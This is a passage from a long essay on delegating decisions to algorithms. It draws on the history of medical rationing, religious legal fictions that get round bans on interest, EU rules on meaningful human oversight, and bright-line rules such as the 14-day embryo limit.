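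| Lottery | Whoever's name comes up | Some patients need the bed more or would benefit more |
| Custom | Whoever doctors have usually favoured | Old habits favour some groups, and few survive scrutiny |

According to a Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices* from the year the book came out, Calabresi finds all four untenable and concludes that societies most often cycle among them. Suppose a hospital replaces a snobbish committee with a lottery. Everyone now has an equal chance, but a dying man of ninety wins a bed that would have saved a mother of four. The public then demands that doctors use their judgment, and a few years later somebody discovers that the doctors favour people like themselves. Bobbitt, writing in Time in 2020, considers this cycling fairly honourable because it gives each neglected value a turn. He thinks less admirable societies use subterfuge to disguise the choice.

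The Kirkus reviewer complained that Calabresi never asks whether a society should reject inventions that create more of these choices. A taboo on delegating decisions to AI would be one way to reject such an invention, but people would then have to choose whose case gets a doctor's attention.

### Who got dialysis

In March 1960, doctors in Seattle fitted a dying machinist with a tube that let them connect him to an artificial kidney repeatedly. He lived another eleven years. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients, but far more people were dying of kidney failure.

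The county medical society appointed seven anonymous volunteers to choose among the applicants. Doctors first removed anyone medically unsuitable and advised the committee to reject children and people over 45, but offered no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor told Alexander (1962), whose article in Life magazine made the committee famous. The volunteers considered drawing lots but decided to weigh each applicant's income, education, marital status, children and prospects. In a discussion that Alexander reconstructed, the surgeon took churchgoing as a sign of character, and the labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. The committee chose a churchgoing businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. It turned down a chemist, an accountant and a housewife who couldn't afford to move to Seattle.

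One member called the committee a buffer for the medical profession. It worked rather like a jury, since its members were unpaid and did not have to give reasons.

The article caused an uproar. Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* describes a 1967 law review article in which David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by the values of the middle-class suburbs. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. They didn't know which method was best but preferred almost any to comparing people's social worth case by case. By 1965 patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and one small town held pancake breakfasts to raise the sum for a young milkman.

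The committee stopped choosing in 1971, once state funds, insurance and donations could pay for every suitable patient. Congress extended similar help to most of the country the following year. Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, reports that Senate aide Jay Constantine asked why kidney patients should come before people who needed long-term cancer treatment. His colleague James Mongan answered that this was the one case where only money separated people from death. On a Saturday morning in September 1972, the Senate debated an amendment to put kidney patients on Medicare, the public insurance for the elderly. It had held no hearings on the amendment, and after about half an hour it voted 52 to 3 in favor, with 45 senators absent.

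Congress had ended the dialysis shortage, but it was still rationing care in less visible ways. Mongan recalled that negotiators from the two chambers rejected Medicare coverage for outpatient prescription drugs and turned to dialysis about an hour later. Senator Russell Long told his House counterpart, who had refused him the drug coverage, "you gotta give me the kidneys". Some patients later went without medicine, but they had no committee to blame because none had chosen which patients would go without.

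The same law put disabled people on Medicare, but only after they had been eligible for disability benefits for two years. Mongan called the delay "Darwinian" and said that half of them died before it ended. That may be an exaggeration, but the delay did save money on people who died waiting, without anyone having to interview them.

The kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007. Sanford says its cost is a main reason Congress has hesitated to create similar programmes for other diseases. The programme has kept many people alive. It also let Americans feel that their country didn't let people die for lack of money, although it still let people with other illnesses die for that reason.

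Experts can also hide a value choice by passing it to someone else. Havighurst and King, in *Liver Transplantation in Massachusetts*, describe how a father's public appeal for his baby daughter, Jamie Fiske, led the state to ask a task force in 1982 whether to permit liver transplants. The task force estimated the cost at $238,800 for each patient who survived a year. It then declared itself "not legitimately constituted" to judge for society whether this was worthwhile, and asked for another committee. Meanwhile, it recommended that hospitals pay for transplants from their existing budgets. A hospital with no spare money would have had to cut some other service, whose patients were unlikely to get as much publicity.

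### Stating the price

Some governments do publish a price for preventing a death. American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Despite its name, the figure doesn't describe what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

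In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency thought its earlier figures had conveyed too much certainty and would keep estimating emission reductions while it considered other methods. A New York Times headline said the EPA now valued human life at zero dollars. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," a spokeswoman replied, according to Carrier Management (2026).

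That is true, but health benefits are easier to overlook when only the costs are in dollars. Newsday reports that the EPA under President Biden estimated that stricter limits on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Joe Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, told Bloomberg Law that the change deprives the public of important knowledge. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that the agency's reasons are unsupported and that it has abandoned its own guidelines.

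The EPA's decisions will still imply a shadow price on life. If it rejects a rule that would cost $500 million and save 100 lives, it implicitly values each life at less than $5 million. People who find it offensive to price a life may therefore have got what they wanted, but regulators may protect lives less as a result.

England is more open about what it will pay for health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, counting a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. In April 2026 its standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 per quality-adjusted life year to £25,000–£35,000. A medicine that adds half a quality-adjusted life year can now cost up to £17,500 more than the existing treatment, compared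 with £15,000 before. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, and it expects to approve three to five more each year under the new threshold. It makes an exception for very rare diseases, for which it can use a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

The increase accompanied a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The UK government also decided to let ministers set the threshold. In its impact assessment, it justified this as a way to increase "democratic control and accountability", which is a fair argument, since voters can remove a minister. But the same regulations remove NICE's duty to consult the public about changes that follow from a minister's direction, as Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) records. When the NHS spends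 more on expensive medicines, it has less to spend on nurses or hip operations. The patients who lose those services are as hard to identify as the ones Massachusetts would have had to disappoint.

### Why companies don't write it down

Companies also have reason to hide such calculations because juries may punish them for making them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet suffered severe burns. The award was so large partly because the company had compared the cost of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design. A judge later reduced it to about $1.1 billion.

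Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish the analysis itself. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each read about a car accident, in versions that varied whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs, even if its analysis was sound. The award went up if the company put a higher value on life, as government agencies do, even though such a company would pay for more safety. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

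Viscusi's result resembles the outrage at Robert, the hospital administrator who thought for too long about whether to save Johnny. The participants may also have been angry for a more ordinary reason, since an analysis proves that the company knew about the danger. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, wasn't surprised by the finding, given the fury at Ford for weighing costs and benefits before rejecting an $11 safety alteration to its Pinto cars. The participants were also answering a survey, whereas a real jury argues about its verdict. In a later experiment, described in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages*, awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial.

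Still, a cautious lawyer would conclude that it is safer for a hospital to let the doctors' veto disappear without comparing their errors with the machine's. If the hospital makes that comparison and decides that doctors should lose their veto, a jury may one day see the analysis.

### How a moral choice becomes a setting

Since March 2018, the NHS has used an algorithm to offer livers from brain-dead donors to particular adults on a national waiting list. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* explains that the algorithm predicts how long each patient would survive with the available liver and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score. A surgeon who thinks the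 liver should go to someone else can't simply redirect it.

The score counts survival over only five years, and this affects who comes first, even though giving each liver to whoever benefits most sounds like a neutral aim. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 40 more years with the liver and 3 without it, while a 60-year-old would live 15 years with it and 1 without. Over their whole lives, the younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 14. Over five years, the younger patient would gain 2 and the older one 4, so the older patient would get the liver.

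There are respectable reasons for a five-year limit, such as the difficulty of predicting survival decades ahead. But the limit also determines how much a young person's later years should count, which few patients would recognise as a moral judgment. Other settings are more obscure, such as the choice of baseline patient and year. A technical paper from NHS Blood and Transplant uses a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the transplant list in 2006 as one baseline, and examines how changing the baseline year could alter patients' scores.

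*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years without harming survival after transplants. Older patients also received livers more often, and death rates became more equal across age groups. But younger patients, who already waited longer, fell further behind, according to agediscrimination.info. In a letter to the Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised the algorithm's implausible results and called for transparency. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that unequal outcomes in such systems follow directly from deliberate choices about whom to put first.

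Returning the decision to doctors wouldn't necessarily make the values easier to see. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, gave hypothetical rationing decisions to 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians. Adding a third patient who shouldn't get the treatment could change which of the other two they chose. Their choices also conflicted with general policies they endorsed. A five-year limit is at least written down, so people can find and dispute it, whereas the Seattle committee could hardly have said how it weighed a patient's number of children against a chemistry degree.

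### Support, triage and efficiency

If handing decisions to AI became taboo but remained profitable, institutions would probably do it under other names. No study has tested this directly, but it fits what happened with dialysis and car safety, and the experiments on redescribing trade-offs suggest that new names can work.

"Decision support" would be the most natural name. It is accurate as long as doctors have time to change the machine's lists, but the hospital can keep using the name after they no longer do. "Triage" would suit software that decides which cases a doctor sees. The company could say that humans make all the difficult decisions, even though the software would decide which ones are difficult and settle the rest. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, the software would be making the second-order decision of which cases get human attention.

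The first-order decision, how much human attention to buy, would appear in the accounts as "efficiency". Bobbitt points out that efficiency isn't a value by itself, because somebody has to say what they want more of. A hospital that cuts its reviewing doctors from ten to two may treat more patients for the same money, but it also leaves fewer decisions that a human can change, and nobody would need to vote on whether machines should have the final say.

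All three words also have honest uses, so campaigning against them would achieve little. It would be more useful to ask how many of last month's decisions a doctor had time to reconsider, and who chose that number.

### Is it ever better to hide the choice?

In his later work, Calabresi partly defends indirect pricing. According to a Cato Institute review, he argues that courts price lives when they award damages for accidents, and that society accepts the huge cost of litigation because pricing lives openly would offend people more. Hiding the price can also help preserve the principle that life is priceless. A country that insists on this principle is being hypocritical, but campaigners can appeal to the principle, as kidney patients did in 1972. If officials announced every year how many people they had decided not to save, the public might get used to such decisions.

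Openness can also backfire. Bobbitt reports that a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, withdrew its rules for rationing care during the pandemic when the public found out about them. Without general rules, the choice falls to individual doctors. Even so, he considers honesty as important as efficiency or equality, and notes that under the American constitution the state is expected to publicly justify its use of coercion. He also doubts that deception can last long when researchers will later collect and examine the data. Young people waiting for livers, for example, could object to the five-year limit only after somebody noticed it.

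I find the defence of concealment much weaker for human authority than for human life. A government can hide how it prices lives and still save more of them next year, perhaps out of shame. But human authority includes the public's power to decide how much to delegate, and people can't use that power if they don't know how much has already been delegated. If the hospital admits that its doctors have time to reconsider only one patient in ten, patients can at least demand that it pay for enough of the doctors' time to reconsider two.

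## Can a prohibition survive in form while its substance disappears?

Observant Jews don't press lift buttons on the Sabbath, because rabbis forbid operating electrical devices that day. Many buildings in Israel therefore have a Sabbath lift, which stops at every floor automatically. Everyone in the building knows that observant residents use it, so the arrangement hides nothing, unlike the budgets and waiting periods that governments use to conceal rationing.

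Religious communities have found many ways to openly get around rules they still revere. Some rely on a legal fiction, in which people accept a form as meeting a rule although everyone knows the substance does not. A doctor's signature on an admissions list she had no time to read could become a similar fiction. Some of the religious fictions have lasted long enough for us to see what happened to the rules.

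### How to earn 5% without charging interest

Jewish law forbids Jews to lend to each other at interest, Islam forbids interest as riba, and the medieval Church condemned it as usury. All three let people profit from trade, and from partnerships in which they could lose their money. A lender who wanted a safe return could therefore try to get one by combining permitted transactions.

Suppose a merchant needs £10,000 for a year and a financier wants 5% for providing it. With an ordinary loan, the merchant would owe £10,500 at the end of the year. Each of these arrangements gives the same result.

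| Arrangement | What the parties do | What the merchant pays after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triple contract (Christian) | The financier puts £10,000 into a partnership with the merchant, pays him £500 to insure it, and sells him the uncertain profits for £1,000 | £10,000 + £1,000 − £500 = £10,500 |
| Heter iska (Jewish) | The financier gives the merchant £10,000 to invest for him. The merchant can swear to the actual profit and hand it over, or pay £500 and keep the rest | £10,000 + £500 = £10,500, if he doesn't swear |
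| Murabaha (Islamic) | The financier buys a van that the merchant wants for £10,000 and sells it to him on credit | £10,500, the price of the van |
| Organised tawarruq (Islamic) | The financier buys metal for £10,000, sells it to the merchant on credit, and arranges for somebody else to buy it from him for £10,000 in cash | £10,500, the price of the metal |

The figures for the triple contract are scaled up from an example in Decock's *In Defense of Commercial Capitalism* (2012). He explains that merchants rarely mentioned three contracts. They took deposits at a fixed return, and sympathetic theologians interpreted this as a partnership, an insurance policy and a sale.

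A murabaha suits a merchant who wants the van, while tawarruq suits one who wants cash. *Tawarruq declared impermissible by the OIC Fiqh Academy* (Islamic Banker, 2009) describes tawarruq as a murabaha with one additional leg. The merchant buys a commodity such as metal on credit and resells it for cash, and may never see it.

The table leaves out fees, and it assumes that nothing goes wrong. If a fire destroys the van before the bank sells it to the merchant, the bank bears the loss, which a lender would not. If the merchant pays late, the bank can't normally charge interest on the delay, because the sale fixed the price. Leonard Lessius, a Jesuit who advised the merchants of Antwerp, argued that even the triple contract left the investor with a real risk, since the merchant's guarantee was worthless if he went bankrupt. But an ordinary loan carries the same risk, since the borrower may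 also go bankrupt.

### A loss that nobody could prove

In a heter iska, the money remains the investor's, so he has to bear any loss. Otherwise the arrangement would be a loan. The fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi Israel Isserlein found a way to protect him. The investor would agree to bear almost every kind of loss, but the parties would presume that any loss was due to the manager's gross negligence unless the town's rabbi and cantor, who would almost certainly know nothing about it, testified otherwise. Isserlein worried that this would make the Torah look like a joke, but he recommended it anyway.

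*Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska* (Rosensweig, 2026) describes a dispute over a modern iska. In January 2024 an investor gave a manager $500,000 under two documents, a promissory note at 4% interest and a heter iska. The manager put the money into a brokerage account, which lost over 75% of its value in seven months. The investor demanded all his money back with interest, and the manager replied that he owed only what was left.

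The Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court, agreed with the manager that the deal was an investment. It still ordered him to repay the full sum plus 4%, because he couldn't prove the loss as the agreement required. He had the bank's statements and offered to bring two bank employees to confirm them. But the judges read the agreement as requiring two religiously qualified witnesses who had seen the loss themselves, and no witnesses had watched the electronic trades.

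Rosensweig sees a problem with this result. Rabbinical authorities allow the heter iska only because the manager could actually avoid payment by proving a loss or swearing that he made no profit. If nobody can witness an electronic trade, and rabbinical courts now avoid administering oaths, he can do neither, and the investment is a loan.

The hospital's duty doctor has a similar problem. The rules let her replace any name on the machine's list, just as the agreement let the manager prove his losses, but with forty lists an hour she may never be able to do it.

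### When even the form disappears

Another legal fiction gets round the Bible's cancellation of debts between Jews every seventh year, the sabbatical year. According to Rothkoff's *Prosbul*, the sage Hillel saw that people were refusing to lend as that year approached, so he introduced a document called the prozbul to protect their loans. By signing it, a creditor in effect entrusted his debts to a court. The court could still collect them, because the biblical rule covers what a "brother" owes and a court did not count as a brother. The debtor had to own some land, but the rabbis accepted a flowerpot as enough.

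The Talmud's editors were uncomfortable with the idea that Hillel had overridden the Bible. Posen Library's *Bavli Gittin* explains that they presented the prozbul as relief from an obligation that earlier rabbis had added, so that no rabbi would have permitted what the Bible prohibited. Samuel, who taught in Babylonia, still called the prozbul an affront to the judges and said he would abolish it if he could. His student Nahman, however, wanted to treat a prozbul as written even when nobody had written one.

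Many communities later behaved much as Nahman wanted. *The Curious Case of Prozbul's Disappearance and Resurgence* (Brody, 2022) shows that for centuries Jews in many countries stopped signing the document but went on collecting their debts. In fifteenth-century Austria, a scholar who signed one would have seemed bizarre. In seventeenth-century Constantinople, leading rabbis would scold a scholar who asked for his debts to be cancelled. People had forgotten they were avoiding the biblical rule because the fiction had made it so easy to avoid.

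The hospital could go through the same stages. At first the doctor would sign lists without reading them, and a few years later a manager would notice that the signature never changed anything and remove it from the form. But the prozbul revived strongly in the second half of the twentieth century, and Brody expected hundreds of thousands of people to sign one at the end of the sabbatical year in 2022. Scholars had kept studying and arguing about the rule while hardly anyone followed it, which may have made a revival easier.

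Jewish farmers in Israel must also leave their fields fallow in the sabbatical year. Since 1889 some rabbis have let them sell the land to a non-Jew for the year and keep farming it, reasoning that the rule applies only to land that Jews own. The buyer doesn't move in, and the farmers get the land back afterwards. The rabbis who first allowed this wanted to save poor settlements from ruin. Israel's Chief Rabbinate still arranges the sales, although the country could now import its food, and many strictly Orthodox Jews refuse to eat the produce.

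The Sabbath lift involves less pretence than the land sale, since nobody claims that the lift belongs to someone else. Its passengers don't operate it, and the slow ride reminds them that it is the Sabbath. Even so, several leading rabbis ruled against such lifts in 2009, partly because a passenger's weight affects how much electricity the motor uses.

### Does the form keep the rule alive?

Many defenders of the heter iska deny that it is a fiction. According to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol II, Part II, Chapter XIX Hetter Iska*, it is neither a subterfuge nor a legal fiction, because a deposit differs from a loan in what the recipient must repay. Bais HaVaad's *Ribbis and the Heter Iska* adds that the parties must understand the whole arrangement, not just sign it, for it to work. But *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol II, Appendices* lets people use a standard loan form if they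 replace the word "interest" with "dividend" or "return" and insert a clause about Jewish law, which makes that understanding less likely.

These devices are easier to defend by their effects. Hillel's prozbul helped poor people, who otherwise could not have found a lender. A murabaha limits how fast a debt can grow. Even an empty form may remind people that the rule exists and that they ought to feel uneasy about breaking it. Melamed, in *Interpersonal Mitzvot*, accepts the heter iska for business and education but warns that it must not make people forget their duty to give interest-free loans to those in need. His warning is sensible, because lenders gradually extended the device from business ventures to loans for consumption, which produce no profit to share.

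Critics reply that a device can satisfy every word of a rule and still defeat its purpose. The most important recent criticism is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's ruling *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)*, issued in April 2009. The Academy, a body of Islamic jurists, allowed classical tawarruq, in which someone buys goods on credit and then sells them for cash to a person other than the original seller. It prohibited the organised version, in which the financier arranges the second sale. The goods and prices may be identical in both, but the Academy saw the organised version as collusion to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba.

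The banks' advertising supports the Academy's position. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law* (2007) quotes a Saudi bank that promised to make the process convenient "so you can get the proceeds in your account quickly". A customer who wanted to trade metal would care about more than how quickly the money arrived.

The ruling against organised tawarruq didn't stop banks from selling it. Parker (2009), in *Tawarruq resolution raises many questions*, reported that bankers welcomed the ruling in principle but wanted to know whether it covered the commodity murabahas they were already selling. By August, according to Zawya (2009), a large Malaysian bank had launched a tawarruq based on mobile-phone airtime, and a prominent Gulf advisory firm had declared the organised version lawful. In Islamic Finance News' *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*, a scholar pointed out that an academy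 of the Muslim World League had already drawn the same distinction. Two learned bodies had therefore condemned organised tawarruq, but neither could force banks to comply.

Christian theologians had a similar argument about the triple contract. Johannes Eck defended it in 1515 at a meeting the Fugger banking family convened. He thought the parties' intention decided what kind of contract they had made, so people who meant to form a partnership weren't lending. Conrad Summenhart had developed much of this reasoning earlier but advised against the contract, because outsiders can't see an intention and would mistake the contract for usury. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto saw no difference between the contract and a usurious loan. Decock concludes that the triple contract and the idea of implicit intention helped to undermine the ban on usury, which few Christians now observe.

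Many Jews and Muslims still observe their bans on interest, so legal fictions don't always destroy a rule. It may help that a heter iska requires a document and a murabaha requires a sale, while Eck's version required only a state of mind. But these religions differ in many other ways, and bankers had strong reasons to want all three exceptions.

In *Legal Fictions* (1967), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller proposed another way to tell harmless fictions from dangerous ones. He thought a fiction is safe only when its users are fully aware that it is false. For example, judges once wrote that a railway had "invited" children to play on an unlocked turntable, so that it would owe them a duty of care. That does no harm as long as everyone remembers that there was no invitation. The investor in the $500,000 case had emailed the manager an article explaining that American courts treat such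 deals as loans, so both men could tell that the deal's form was a fiction.

Nominal oversight doesn't meet Fuller's condition. The hospital's managers may know that the doctor signs without reading the notes, but a patient who reads that a doctor approved the decision will probably believe it, and after a few months the doctor may too. Awareness wouldn't make the fiction harmless either, because a patient who knows that nobody read his notes still can't get anyone to read them.

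### Human oversight on paper

European law already tries to stop human oversight from becoming a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when a law authorises the decision, or when the decision is necessary for a contract. Because an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee routinely approve the software's decisions, European data-protection authorities have advised that the human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

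In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

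By the same reasoning, the hospital's system would be deciding who gets a bed if the duty doctor nearly always approved its lists. But the Court didn't say how often a human must depart from a score before the decision counts as human. The hospital could also ask patients for explicit consent. Few people in an ambulance would refuse, but a regulator might doubt that they had consented freely.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, reverse their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include triage of emergency patients, so the Act might well cover the hospital's system.

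These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, Article 14 won't set a minimum time for each decision or require evidence that reviewers ever change one.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but that review can be very short. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. At that speed, reviewing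 300,000 claims took about 100 hours, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. That may be true, but a patient whose claim Cigna denied could still get the bill.

Such cases support Ben Green's argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people often can't do what the policies ask of them, partly because they are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also thinks the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about systems that governments shouldn't use. A legislature that would never let a machine decide who goes to prison might accept one that "assists" a judge,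 even if the judge always agrees with it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm.

The nominal overseer can suffer too. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Many people blamed the operators, but a control-room light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Similarly, if the bed system leaves a dying patient off its list, the company can point out that the duty doctor signed the list.

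### Four tests of real authority

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A doctor who approves forty lists an hour has 90 seconds for each, or 4.5 seconds per patient if each list has twenty names. If she needs three minutes to reconsider each patient properly, she can review only one list an hour.

She also needs enough information to disagree. If she sees only a ranking and a score, she can't tell whether the ranking takes into account a change in a patient's condition since the morning. She should see the main reasons for the ranking and the patient's notes, and be able to talk to the nurse at the bedside. An explanation written by the company to make its rankings sound sensible could make her more likely to approve a bad ranking.

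The hospital should also measure how often doctors reverse the machine's decisions, and whether the reversals take effect. The rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a doctor who changes one list in a thousand may be inattentive or may have an excellent machine. Airports test the staff who search X-ray images for weapons by inserting fake weapons into some of the images. The hospital could insert 50 lists with serious known mistakes into a month's work, and intercept them before they affected anyone. A doctor who corrected 40 of them would plainly be exercising some authority, whereas one who corrected two would mostly be signing whatever the machine produced. The hospital shouldn't set a target for reversals, though, because busy doctors could meet it by swapping names at random.

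Finally, overruling the machine must not burden the doctor more than agreeing with it. If she has to justify her decision in writing only when she overrules the machine, she will learn to agree with it, even if her manager accepts every justification. The hospital could ask for an equally brief reason whether she agrees or disagrees, and it shouldn't count disagreements against her when it considers her for promotion.

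She also has to worry about being blamed. If she overrules the machine and the patient dies, a lawyer will ask why she ignored a system that makes fewer errors than doctors do. If she approves a fatal mistake, the lawyer will ask why she signed. The law could make the hospital and the company pay for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching, which would give them a reason to allow her more time.

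## Does a taboo on delegating authority need a bright line?

Suppose the hospital agrees that its doctors need three minutes to reconsider each patient. A manager who has to save money will ask why two and a half minutes wouldn't do, and nobody will have a good answer. Next year she can ask the same about two. A bright line would give her less to bargain over, because it is a rule with few borderline cases, which makes a breach easy to recognise.

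### Why "none" is easier to keep than "a few"

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how enemies who distrust each other, and may not even be talking, keep a war limited. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. Most people in his small sample from Connecticut chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People choose the booth because they expect the other person to expect it, even though it isn't an especially good place to meet.

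Schelling argues that limits in war work in a similar way. Each side needs a stopping place that the other will also recognise, such as a river, a border or a ban on one kind of weapon. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War mostly kept off the battlefield. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom, which the enemies had no way to settle.

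Schelling's main example was nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States built small ones, and President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them like a bullet. Schelling accepted that a small nuclear bomb might do no more damage than a large ordinary one, but he thought the difference mattered because everybody believed in it. If a country used one small bomb against a ship, the next limit might be two bombs, or only ships, or only at sea, and its enemy might settle on a different limit. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Limits on how many weapons a country may own have not lasted as well, and New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because countries give up more by destroying warheads than by not firing them.

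Schelling's argument explains where a limit is likely to settle better than why anyone respects it. Even without a taboo, fear of retaliation would have restrained the nuclear powers, at least from attacking each other. Ordinary people may not hold the taboo very firmly. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely. The line may therefore have survived more because leaders fear what would follow a first use than because of public revulsion.

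### What a bright line costs

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave someone to judge their conduct afterwards. "Do not exceed 60 miles per hour" is a rule and "drive carefully" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule makes more sense when the same situation keeps coming up.

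Rules also give the wrong result in some cases. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who can't be sure whether a train is coming must stop, and if necessary get out and look. Seven years later it heard the case of a man who couldn't see past parked railway wagons. By the time he had walked to the track, looked and returned to his truck, a train could have arrived. The court went back to asking whether a driver had been reasonably careful.

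Suppose the hospital's rule that a doctor must decide every admission produces the wrong result in 2% of cases, and a standard under which doctors decide only "difficult" admissions would reduce that to 1%. If a wrong result costs £5,000 on average, the standard would save £50 per admission (1% of £5,000). It is worth having only if settling which cases are difficult costs less than £50 per admission.

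The calculation assumes that whoever applies the standard is impartial. A manager who saves money whenever a case counts as easy will probably classify too many cases as easy, and if that raises the error rate to 2%, the standard loses its advantage. This is the best reason for a bright line on delegation, because the people who judge borderline cases will often gain from delegating. However, if a rule sets an exact limit, they may delegate right up to it.

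### Fourteen days

A line can last for decades without marking any deep moral difference. In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than the others, but concluded that the public needed a precise limit. The British Medical Association favoured a limit of 14 days, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists favoured 17, when the nervous system begins to form.

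The committee set the limit for embryo research at 14 days. At about 15 days the primitive streak appears, a faint band of cells that marks where the body will form, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. Someone who thinks that an individual begins at that point has a reason for the limit, and people who disagree can still easily tell whether it has been kept. Three of the sixteen members rejected embryo research altogether, but Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries and scientific bodies adopted it.

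For a long time the 14-day rule on embryo research did not restrict researchers in practice, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. Then in May 2016 two teams, in Cambridge and New York, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. *Nature* published one of the studies alongside a call for scientists to revisit the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did so the following year. Supporters say that the extra two weeks could help explain miscarriage and birth defects, and that after 28 days researchers can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead.

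The rule did stop the two teams, but it went untested for 32 years and came under pressure as soon as it began to limit research. A numerical limit is also easier to change than a total ban, because allowing any amount means abandoning the ban. Warnock still defended the limit, arguing that only a fixed limit can prevent a slippery slope. Meanwhile, scientists have learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. These have no day of fertilisation to count from, so even a clear limit in days may stop fitting the research it was written to govern.

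### Three ways to describe human control

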